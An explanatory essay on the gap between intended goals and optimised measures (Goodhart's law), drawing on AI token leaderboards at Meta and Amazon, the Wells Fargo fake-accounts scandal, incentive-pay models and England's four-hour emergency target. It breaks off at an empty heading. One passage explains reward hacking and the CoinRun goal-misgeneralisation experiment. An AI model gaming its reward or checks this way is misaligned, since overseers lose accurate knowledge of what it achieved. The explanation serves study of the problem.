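# The alignment gap between intended goals and optimised objectives, from management targets to fast AI agents

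## What the gap is and why a measure is not a goal

The alignment gap is the difference between what someone intends when they delegate a task and what the behaviour of whoever does it actually promotes. In economics, the principal is the person or body that delegates, and the agent is whoever or whatever carries out the task, such as an employee, a program or an AI model. The principal's intended goal includes conditions that nobody wrote down, such as staying within the law or not wasting money. Principals can seldom observe or reward that goal directly, so they rely on a measure, which is a number, test or score that stands in for the goal. The research literature often calls this a proxy. An agent that can raise the measure without serving the goal may well do so, and people have described the results in central banking, schools, company management and, more recently, the training of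 AI models.

### The AI-use leaderboards of 2026

One clear case comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook, where an employee built an internal ranking of colleagues by how much AI they used. The news site The Information reported on it in early April 2026. The ranking was called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), it covered more than 85,000 staff and counted their tokens, the fragments of text (about four characters each) that language models process. It listed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In one 30-day period, staff used more than 60 trillion tokens.

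Meta's management had asked staff for impact, not token use. Its head of personnel, Janelle Gale, had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company changed its performance reviews so that top performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more. Impact was the intended goal, and tokens were the measure. Someone who gets a lot done with AI will use a lot of tokens, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on them and was five to ten times as productive. But a token count only measures how much AI someone used, not what they achieved with it.

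AI agents made the token count easy to inflate. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, reading files or running code without a person typing each instruction. Meta's top user used 281 billion tokens in the month. At about 30 tokens for a prompt of a sentence or two, a person would have had to type more than nine billion prompts to reach that total, or some 3,600 every second. Only software running by itself reaches such totals. The Decoder reported in *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* that some staff left agents running for hours to inflate their token counts. Munis calculated that, at list prices, the top user alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

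In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quoted people at Meta who called the work of those at the top of the board throwaway. An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar dashboard, explained how to raise the number by asking the AI questions that the documentation already answers, having it prototype features only to discard them, and giving it jobs that would be faster to do by hand. This is gaming, which means raising the measure in ways that do not serve the intended goal. Some of these tricks even harmed the goal, because they slowed the work down.

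How far gaming goes depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely an agent searches for ways to raise the measure. Tens of thousands of people were on the leaderboard, competing for titles, so someone was bound to notice that an agent doing nothing useful scored as highly as a useful one.

In May the Financial Times reported much the same at Amazon. According to The Decoder's summary, *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, employees used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for setting up AI agents, to run unnecessary tasks, a practice the industry has nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". Amazon's management wanted over 80% of developers to use AI each week. Officially, token counts played no part in performance reviews, but *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that employees worried managers watched the numbers anyway.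 In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, one employee admitted to cheating after managers complained of too little AI use.

Both boards closed soon after outsiders learned of them. Meta's came down two days after the story according to Munis, and one day after according to Gergely. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, dates the end of Amazon's board, Kirorank, to May, within three weeks of the Financial Times report. Not all of the stated reasons point to gaming. The notice on Meta's dashboard attributed the closure to the leak of its data, and the company said that the employee who built it had taken it down unprompted. Amazon officially said that its board had done its job of encouraging people to use AI, but Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the board had pushed up costs and that they should not "use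 AI just for the sake of using AI". Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* adds that Amazon turned to a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is closer to the goal, but someone still has to decide which code is useful.

Token counts can be informative even though they make poor targets. In an October memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Amazon's engineering leaders conceded that such metrics are "deeply flawed" and that using them as targets could drive up costs, but also wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Both statements can be true, because a correlation found among people who use tokens in the course of their work may not hold among people who are trying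 to raise their token counts. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo advises managers to look at the lightest users to find out what is stopping them, and at the heaviest to check whether delivery has risen to match. Managers who follow this advice use token counts to decide what to investigate, and problems start when the counts replace the investigation.

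By Gergely's account, the online retail company Shopify had run a token leaderboard since 2025 with better results. Its head of engineering checked what the top spenders were doing, so anyone using tokens for show risked an awkward conversation. Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and added automatic cut-offs for spikes in spending. Companies also had a respectable reason to encourage AI use, since teams cannot benefit from tools they never try. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, cites a survey by DORA, a research programme on software teams, in which roughly 30% of developers trusted AI output "a little" or "not at all". Conaway still judges that the drawbacks of the leaderboards outweigh the benefits, and opinion in the industry has moved that way. In the survey behind LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long*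 (2026), 58% of respondents said that their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use, and 57% called the method ineffective at gauging real value.

### Kerr, Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

None of this would have surprised Steven Kerr, a management scholar who in 1975 published an essay with the title "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of Kerr's examples was the university, which hopes that professors will teach well and rewards them almost entirely for research. Kerr's complaint needs no dishonest worker and no faulty statistic. People respond sensibly to what pays, and the mistake lies with whoever set the reward. (Economists later built formal models of distorted incentives on the same idea.)

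Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr's essay in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that under some conditions they do well to reward one and hope for the other. In October, Amazon kept counting tokens while asking engineers for good judgement, which on this view is not obviously foolish. It depends on whether anything besides the request encourages good judgement, such as a manager who looks at the work.

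Charles Goodhart, a British economist, came to the problem from central banking. In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, because past data showed steady relationships between money and the wider economy. Those relationships then broke down. In a text that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat anyway, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the quantities the authorities had targeted. This led him to remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". His conference paper is easiest to find in a 1984 reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management*.

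Some evidence supports Goodhart's observation. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a research paper from Australia's central bank, describes a 1985 comparison of developed economies by the economist Andersen. In each country, the measure of the money supply that policy targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the measures that policy left alone. The untargeted measures serve as a rough control because they went through the same oil shock. But central banks did not choose their targets at random, so the targeted measures may have differed from the others in other ways.

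In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim than Goodhart's. He wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative social indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was school testing. An achievement test can be a useful sign of what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but once test scores become the aim of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching itself gets worse. Goodhart's remark covers only the first loss, in which a statistic stops being informative. There were signs of both losses at Meta. Engineers there told Gergely about service outages that they traced to careless AI-written code.

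The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, in a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was condensing a phrase Keith Hoskin had used the year before. Strathern's example was that the more everyone expects students to leave with an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn from that degree about a particular student. Goodhart's law now usually means this broad version, that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target.

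Who said it first is disputed. Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that the credit probably belongs to Campbell, whose law exists in versions going back to 1969, and Jerome Ravetz described the gaming of goals in a 1971 book. The answer depends largely on what counts as the same idea. Goodhart wrote about statistical relationships under government control, Campbell about corruption, and Kerr about pay, and their points look like a single discovery only in the later, looser wording.

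### Four ways a measure fails

That looseness is a problem because measures fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four kinds. In each, optimising a measure causes the statistical relationship between the measure and the goal to collapse.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
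| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors | The candidate with the best interview score tends to be somewhat worse than the score suggests |
| Extremal | Extreme scores arise in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows for |
| Causal | The principal's own action changes how measure and goal relate | Windmills on a site with high wind readings slow the wind there |
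| Adversarial | An agent with other aims exploits the measure | People who can earn a bounty for dead cobras breed cobras |

The cobra story, which belongs to colonial India, may be a legend. The wind gauge and the windmills are Manheim and Garrabrant's own illustrations.

Regressional failure is the least intuitive of these because it happens even when the test is fair and nobody cheats. Suppose nine people take a test, one for each combination of true quality (40, 50 or 60) and luck on the day, which takes away 10 points, does nothing or adds 10. Their scores are as follows.

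| True quality | Bad luck (−10) | No luck (0) | Good luck (+10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The test has no bias, because luck averages out to zero over the whole group. But the top scorer has a score of 70 and a true quality of 60, so the score overstates true quality by 10 points. The two people who scored 60 have true qualities of 50 and 60, so their scores overstate it by 5 points on average. Those who scored 50 have an average true quality of 50. The overstatement appears only among high scorers, and it grows with the score, because good luck is part of how people get a high score.

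In general, if the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

expected true quality = average + r × (score − average),

where r is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. Here r is one half, as it is in the table of nine people. (Variance is the usual measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation.) A principal who takes scores at face value will therefore expect twice the improvement over the average that selection in fact delivers.

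The formula also shows that searching among more people finds someone better but widens the gap between score and true quality. Suppose true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 10, and average quality is 50. The best score among 100 people will be about 85 on average, and the person who earned it will have a true quality of about 68. Among 10,000 people, the best score will be about 104 and the true quality about 77. The gap grows from about 18 points to 27. Regressional failure on its own therefore disappoints the principal without doing harm, at least when very large errors are as rare as they are here. If errors are occasionally enormous, further search can stop improving true quality. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids regressional failure.

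The AI-use leaderboards were mainly a case of adversarial failure. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the "normal cobra effect", the principal adds an incentive and the agent then finds another cause of the measure, which the principal had ignored or assumed would stay constant. For tokens, that cause was pointless work. Counting tokens more precisely would not have prevented it, although more precise tests do help against bad luck in hiring. Inspecting the work and lowering the stakes attached to the number both help against gaming. The leaderboards also involved extremal failure. Whatever Meta's managers knew about the link between tokens and productivity came from people who used AI in ordinary amounts. Across 85,000 staff the average was about 700 million tokens a month, and the top user consumed about 400 times that.

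Manheim and Garrabrant add that how much all these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure, so they consider the effects "especially critical" for artificial intelligence. The arithmetic above supports a modest form of this claim, since the overstatement grew as the search grew. It does not show how much worse the problem gets when the agent can also invent ways of cheating.

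### The goal, the reward and the agent's own aims

Goodhart's law involves the intended goal, the measure, and whatever the agent is after, though discussions of it often distinguish only the first two. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, an incentive adds the measure to the goal the agent already had rather than replacing it, so the original goal still shapes what the agent does.

Microsoft had put up a dashboard that counted tokens, to promote AI use and experimentation. The engineer who inflated token counts there was fairly new at the company and worried about job security, and wanted only to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to top the ranking. At Salesforce, a business software company, a tool displayed a minimum expected spend on AI, and staff could look up what their colleagues spent. Gergely found that many of them worked out a figure slightly above the average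 and burned enough tokens to reach it. Someone who wanted tokens for their own sake would have had no reason to stop there, but these people wanted to be left alone, so the measure mattered to them only until they had used enough tokens for that.

The same goes for pay. An employee who would rather have a quiet life than a sales bonus will do enough to avoid attention and forgo the rest of the bonus. A manager who assumes that employees want the bonus may raise it and see very little change. To predict a reward's effect, the principal has to know something about the agent's aims as well as the measure.

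The principal's aims can be unclear too. One long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely that the real goal of the leaderboard was to increase AI use, because records of staff working with AI could help to train Meta's next coding model. If so, the gap between the token count and the goal was much smaller than it looked. The theory does not fit easily with Munis's report that an employee built the board independently. Still, nobody can say how far behaviour has strayed from a goal without knowing what the goal was.

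Sometimes people stop distinguishing a measure from its goal. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this surrogation in 2012. For instance, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction comes to treat the survey score as if it were satisfaction itself. In their studies, managers chose options that maximised the measure even when those options worked against the strategy behind it. Incentive pay strengthened this tendency, which persisted after the researchers removed the incentive. Paying managers on several measures instead of one reduced the added effect of pay. Later work by Tayler and other colleagues found surrogation even among managers who had only seen a measure and were not paid on it. If that result carries over to software companies, telling Amazon's staff that token counts would not affect their reviews could not have been enough to stop them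 treating the counts as a goal.

Surrogation differs from gaming, although the two can produce the same behaviour. The Microsoft engineer knew that the tokens were worthless, whereas a manager who is surrogating believes that the rising number is the success, and so has no reason to look for the gap.

It is harder to know what an agent is after when the agent is an AI model, because nobody can simply ask it and trust the answer. Developers train many current models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces some behaviour, such as an answer, a move in a game or a piece of code, and a scoring procedure gives it a number, the reward. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. Much of the method's appeal is that developers never have to spell out how to do the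 task. Over many repetitions, the model improves at whatever the scoring procedure in fact rewards. The score may come from a fixed rule, such as whether the code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict human approval. When an AI system earns its reward or passes its check in a way its makers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

It is tempting to infer that a model trained like this wants reward, as an employee might want a bonus. That does not follow. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses in deciding which adjustments to make. The model itself may never receive that number as an input, and once training is over there is usually no reward to be had. What training leaves behind is a set of tendencies that earned reward in the situations that came up. A model could in principle come to pursue the reward itself,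 and nothing in the method rules that out. But quite different aims can lead to identical behaviour during training, and then the reward cannot tell them apart. ("Aim" here means no more than what a model's behaviour steers towards when circumstances change.)

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a program that headed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that headed for the end. The researchers then put the coin somewhere else. The trained program jumped over the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

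## Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Langosco and colleagues found out what their program had learned by moving the coin. A company's staff can't be tested so cleanly, but the American bank Wells Fargo comes closer than most to providing such a test, because it raised its sales targets for years, then lowered and finally abolished them, and kept statistics on misconduct throughout. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors (board members from outside its management), describes what went wrong. The directors' lawyers, from the firm Shearman & Sterling, interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents.

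Tayan recounts in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* that the bank's published vision was about "building lifelong relationships one customer at a time" and had nothing to do with pushing products. But the bank counted products, such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Its managers had good reasons to like cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Customers with several products were more profitable, and the bank knew more about them when it decided on a loan. Someone who trusts a bank may well take out a mortgage there as well as a current account, so the number of products per household was a fair sign of a good relationship. But a banker could also add products without improving the relationship.

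### From the annual plan to the branch

The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, raised its sales goals every year until 2013. Carrie Tolstedt headed it from 2007, and her head of planning and finance, Matthew Raphaelson, was responsible for the goals. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because the leadership expected only half of the regions to meet them. Regional managers also pointed out that each year's goals started from the previous year's sales, including "junk" accounts that met no customer's need. Suppose a branch can find 100 people a year who have a use for a new account, and its target starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year. After five years the target is about 128, so the branch can meet it only by opening about 28 accounts that customers have no use for, and if it does, the next year's target is set by adding to 128.

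The goals passed down from regions to districts, branches and individual bankers, and managers ranked people against one another at each level. Wells Fargo's directors heard repeatedly about the "Motivator" reports, daily and monthly rankings that some managers "lived and died by". Staff could also look up their own scorecards, which the bank updated every day. Tayan writes that if a branch missed its daily target, the bank added the shortfall to the next day's target.

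Sales pressure was worst in January, when the bank ran a campaign called "Jump into January". From 2003, it set higher daily targets for the month and encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives as prospects. Some bankers held back accounts in December so that they would count in January. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and the managers under them had to run between the lines to a whiteboard and report their sales. Arizona rose from last to first in the regional rankings within two years under Pam Conboy, a manager whose methods included several calls a day about sales results. Tolstedt presented Conboy as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study Arizona's methods.

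Bankers also earned bonuses for sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about 11 qualifying sales a day could receive $500 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could receive $800. According to Tayan, bonuses were up to 15 or 20% of salary for personal bankers and up to 3% for tellers. Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in a dismissal or resignation. The employees the bank had caught often mentioned sales pressure but rarely mentioned their bonuses.

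They had a reason to say fear drove the cheating, since that sounds better than cheating for money, and the lawyers had not sampled the records at random. But the bank's own investigators had reached the same conclusion in 2004, writing that the incentive to cheat came from "the fear of losing their jobs". After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales goals, so a banker who fell short risked a bad review as well as a lost bonus. Managers sometimes moved or dismissed people who missed their goals, although the directors could not establish how many. A smaller bonus would not have removed these risks. The next account could be worth far more than its share of an $800 bonus to a banker who was one short of the goal at closing time.

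### Unfunded accounts and dismissals

The bank's best indicator of quality was the funding rate, the share of new current and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. People leave accounts empty for many reasons, but a falling rate suggests that the bank is opening more accounts that customers don't want. FTI Consulting, a forensic accounting firm that worked for the directors, compared this rate with records of alleged sales misconduct.

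| Indicator | Early figure | Worst figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding rate | about 90% (2005) | below 80% (2012) | above 95% (2016) |
| Allegations per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |

The bank's growth over these years explains only part of the increase, because allegations per employee also nearly tripled up to the peak. Wells Fargo's directors concluded that misconduct rose as the goals became harder to reach. The timing supports their conclusion but does not prove it, because the bank lowered its goals and tightened its checks at about the same time. The Los Angeles Times also exposed the practice in the quarter when allegations peaked, which may have prompted more people to come forward. These events do not explain the six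 years of increase before then, when goals were still rising. The January figures also support the directors' conclusion, because the funding rate in January was below the monthly average every year from 2008 on.

The funding rate is imperfect evidence because the bank made it a target too. From 2010, district managers needed a rate of 85% or risked losing part of their bonus. Conboy told one of them to stay within the 87.5% guideline and to remember the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded, meaning missed sales. According to one investigation record, a new account needed $100 before the banker got credit for it, so some bankers moved money from the customer's existing account or deposited their own and then withdrew it. The bank called this simulated funding. The true rate in 2012 was therefore probably even lower than the recorded one.

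Most of the improvement in the funding rate up to 2015 looks real. The bank had made the rate part of ordinary bankers' pay by the end of 2013, so bankers could have raised it by moving money around. If they had, the number of accounts with signs of simulated funding should have gone up. That number peaked in early 2012 and again in the third quarter of 2013, then fell steadily until the data ended in July 2015.

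Nobody knows exactly how many accounts lacked the customer's permission. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that staff might have opened without permission between May 2011 and July 2015 and funded in this way. The usual figure of about 2 million includes credit cards, and also covers suspected rather than proven cases. About 115,000 of these accounts incurred fees, totalling $2.6 million.

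The misconduct barely changed the number that the bank's leaders cared about. In late 2013 Wells Fargo reported 6.16 products per household. FTI Consulting recalculated the figure without any of the unfunded or suspect accounts, and it never fell by more than 0.04 in any quarter. A fake account could help a banker meet a daily target while making almost no difference to the bank-wide figure. The bank's leaders could therefore believe, correctly, that fake accounts were not the source of their cross-selling record, and still miss the scale of the misconduct in the branches.

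### Warnings, dismissals and the board

The bank had many warnings. Its investigators counted 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. In August 2004 one of their managers reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating. Two other banks had substantially reduced dismissals for sales gaming by changing their incentives, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider cutting or abolishing its goals and stop threatening people's jobs over them. The report went to the chief auditor and several others, but Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that it went higher. A task force wrote to Tolstedt that December but left out the findings. Tolstedt had already told John Stumpf, a senior executive who became chief executive in 2007, in an email that year that a bank which rewards only sales per day is "asking for trouble".

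In 2012 an internal team recommended that the bank stop raising the goals. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, argued for lower goals and raised her concerns with the bank's chief risk officer. Tolstedt then told her to stop talking to him. The Community Bank's leaders thought that regional managers were bargaining for an easier year, and feared that stricter quality rules would reduce good sales along with bad ones. They called the unwanted accounts "slippage", and witnesses recalled that Raphaelson considered ten bad accounts acceptable for the sake of one good one.

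The bank mostly responded by dismissing the people it caught, which did not remove the reason for cheating. It dismissed about 1,000 people a year, or 1% of the division's staff, and Stumpf took comfort from the figure because it seemed to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and they were different people each year. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations. Staff turnover was at least 30% a year throughout that period, so the bank was constantly hiring inexperienced people and giving them much the same goals.

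Other safeguards failed in less obvious ways. The human resources, legal and audit departments each handled individual complaints or lawsuits without connecting them. Stumpf also relied on good results from surveys of customers and staff, but some employees had been entering false phone numbers so that survey callers could not reach unhappy customers. In one branch, staff deleted at least 192 numbers. In May 2015 Stumpf wrote that about two-thirds of the dismissals were for gaming the monitoring, such as by changing phone numbers. He offered this as reassurance, although it was a reason to stop trusting the surveys.

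The board learned of the problem late. Managers first listed sales practices as a "noteworthy risk" in February 2014, after the newspaper articles. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the division, but the presentation it received mentioned only 230. There had been 1,327 in 2014 alone. Tolstedt's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, had disputed the investigators' data, and the total was left out of the report. The directors learned about the 5,300 dismissals only in September 2016, from the bank's settlements with the authorities. This account comes from the board's own investigation, and the board had an interest in finding that managers misled it. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. However, the figures come from dated documents, and the directors also criticised themselves for accepting vague assurances and for not pressing Stumpf hard enough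 to replace Tolstedt.

### Penalties and the end of the restrictions

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles. The bank abolished product sales goals from 1 October. It also raised the fixed part of branch employees' pay, tied the rest to customer service and began emailing customers to confirm that they had asked for each new account. The directors took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior managers. In February 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that the bank would pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations into the sales practices.

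In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted that cap on 3 June 2025, after outside reviews of the bank's governance and risk management, but kept the other conditions in force (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the whole action on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026), the bank now has no public consent orders, the binding agreements through which regulators require a bank to fix its problems. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* still counts one remaining public enforcement action of some kind. Some of the orders were unrelated to sales goals. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Feds lift Wells Fargo $2T asset cap penalty*, a 2022 order for nearly $4 billion concerned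 car loans, mortgages and the management of deposit accounts.

### The economics of a distorted measure

Economists long modelled employees as if each had a single task. In such a model, stronger incentives produce more work, and the main argument against them is risk, because people dislike pay that depends on luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers jobs with several tasks, or with one task that has several sides. In such jobs, incentive pay also directs people's attention. With school tests, Campbell's example, a teacher whose pay depends on the scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity or spoken English. A factory worker on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, or neglect the machines.

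A small model, based on George Baker's 1992 and 2002 papers on such measures, shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a banker can put effort into finding customers an account they will use (a₁) and into opening accounts that nobody needs (a₂). Neither effort can be negative. Three assumptions complete the model.

- The value to the bank is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. Take f = (1, −0.5), so that a unit of useful effort adds 1 and a unit of useless effort destroys 0.5.
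- The measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Take g = (1, 1), because the sales count includes both kinds of account.
- Effort costs the banker half of |a|², which here means ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit is harder than the one before.

The bank cannot see a₁ and a₂ separately. It pays b for every unit of measured sales, plus a fixed wage. The banker chooses the efforts that maximise

b(a₁ + a₂) − ½(a₁² + a₂²).

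One more unit of useful effort earns b and costs a₁, so the banker stops at a₁ = b. The same reasoning gives a₂ = b. In general a = b g, so the banker spreads effort according to what the measure counts. The value weights f do not appear in the banker's choice.

The net value of the arrangement is the value to the bank minus the cost of the banker's effort. The bonus cancels out, since the banker gains what the bank pays. The bank ends up bearing the cost of the effort, because nobody takes a job that does not pay enough to make up for the work. With these numbers, the net value is 0.5b − b².

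| Bonus per unit, b | Measured sales | Value to the bank | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | −0.1875 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best bonus is b = 0.25, which yields a net value of 0.0625. If the bank could direct effort itself, it would ask for one unit of useful effort and none of the other kind, for a net value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, eight times as much. At b = 0.5 the net value falls to zero, and any stronger bonus is worse than none. Measured sales and the value to the bank before the cost of effort both keep rising as the bonus increases, so the bank could not tell from its sales or revenue figures that the bonus was too high.

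Now suppose that the bank could count only the accounts that customers use, so that g = (1, 0). The best bonus is then 1, which produces the full 0.5. The same bonus loses 0.5 on the distorted measure. When the measure is distorted, a weak incentive can beat a strong one because employees respond eagerly to pay.

The general formula for the best bonus is b = f·g / |g|², or zero if that comes out negative. The best bonus therefore depends heavily on how much harm a useless account does. If such an account destroys as much value as a useful one creates, so that f = (1, −1), the best bonus is zero. Raphaelson's tolerance for ten poor accounts per good one makes sense only if a poor account does the bank almost no harm. The bank's managers believed for years that the harm was that small, because they looked for it mainly in fees and penalties and did not count the misuse of customers' personal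 details or the risk to the bank's reputation.

A measure can be bad because it is distorted or because it is noisy, and Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treats these as separate properties. Distortion corresponds to the angle between f and g, which is about 72 degrees in the example. At 90 degrees the best bonus is zero. Noise is the part of the measure that depends on luck, and it weakens the best bonus because most people want extra pay for putting up with an uncertain income. In the linear model that Holmstrom and Milgrom use, the formula becomes

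b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²),

where r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. If rσ² is 2, for example, the best bonus in the banker's case drops from 0.25 to 0.125. As with the token counts, more precise counting helps only against the noise, and Wells Fargo, which updated its scorecards daily, was not short of sales data.

The example is more favourable to bonuses than Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model in one respect. Its two kinds of effort do not compete, so a stronger bonus also increases useful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the burden on the employee depends on total effort, so any reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can then be a fixed wage, even if some of the work is easy to measure and employees respond strongly to incentives. This assumes that people do some work without a bonus, as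 most salaried employees do. They think this result helps explain why managers of company-owned shops often get no incentive pay while franchisees who run identical shops face strong incentives, and why a newspaper may pay freelancers by the word but its own reporters a salary.

They also point out that a principal can influence behaviour without paying for it. An employer can encourage a neglected task by removing the reward for a competing one, or can forbid some actions outright. It can also put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and reserve strong incentives for the first job. Wells Fargo eventually did the first two. Abolishing product goals made customer service more attractive without spending more on it, and the emails to new account holders made unauthorised accounts harder to hide.

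The model simplifies Wells Fargo's incentives by assuming a constant rate per sale. The bank set thresholds instead, so an extra account was worth little to someone safely above the goal and a great deal to someone just below it. The threat of dismissal also has to count as part of b, although it wasn't in the bonus plan. The model doesn't imply that every distorted target does harm. A bonus of 0.25 was still better than none, and England's four-hour target for emergency departments seems to have done some good in spite of gaming.

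### When payment by results works

Despite what happened at Wells Fargo, paying for performance often works very well. The standard example is Edward Lazear's "Performance Pay and Productivity" (2000). Lazear studied Safelite, an American company that replaces broken car windscreens, which in the mid-1990s switched from paying its fitters by the hour to paying them by the windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of this came from the same people working faster, and the rest came largely from the company attracting and keeping faster fitters. Pay rose by about a tenth for a given worker, and profits rose as well. Safelite would have missed these gains if it had refused to use piece rates on principle.

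The model explains both cases, because a windscreen count was much closer to what Safelite wanted than an account count was to what Wells Fargo wanted. Fitters could not increase the count with work that no one had asked for, because they could only replace a windscreen when a customer turned up with a broken one. They could have rushed, but a poorly fitted windscreen soon leaks or comes loose. When the customer complained, the company could trace the job to the fitter, who then had to redo it without pay. In the model's terms, Safelite had something close to g = (1, 0), so a strong incentive was the right choice.

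More careful counting alone would not have given Wells Fargo the same result. The bank's introduction of the funding rate was a sensible attempt to count better accounts, but a banker could open an account without the customer and also deposit the $100. A windscreen fitter needed a customer to start the job and had to satisfy that customer at the end.

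## The four-hour emergency target in England

A quick departure from an emergency department is a less reliable sign of good work than a replaced windscreen, because staff can hurry patients out without treating them any better. England's National Health Service (NHS) nevertheless put heavy pressure on hospitals to move patients out of the department quickly. Hospitals gamed the measure, but the target still appears to have saved lives.

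The government announced the target in 2000 as one of several promises to shorten waits. From December 2004 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The four hours cover the whole visit, including tests and treatment. In November 2010 the government lowered the 98% requirement to 95%.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes the pressure on hospitals to meet the target. Managers whose hospitals kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, while an average emergency visit earned it $140. Hospitals installed software that tracked every patient's time and warned doctors as the limit approached, and most employed someone to monitor these times.

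The government wanted emergency patients to get good, prompt care, but the target measured only how quickly they left the emergency department. It did not cover the accuracy of the diagnosis, the treatment on the ward or time spent in an ambulance outside. It also gave hospitals little reason to hurry once a patient had passed four hours, since stays of five and fifteen hours counted as the same failure.

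### Ambulances, trolleys and patient surveys

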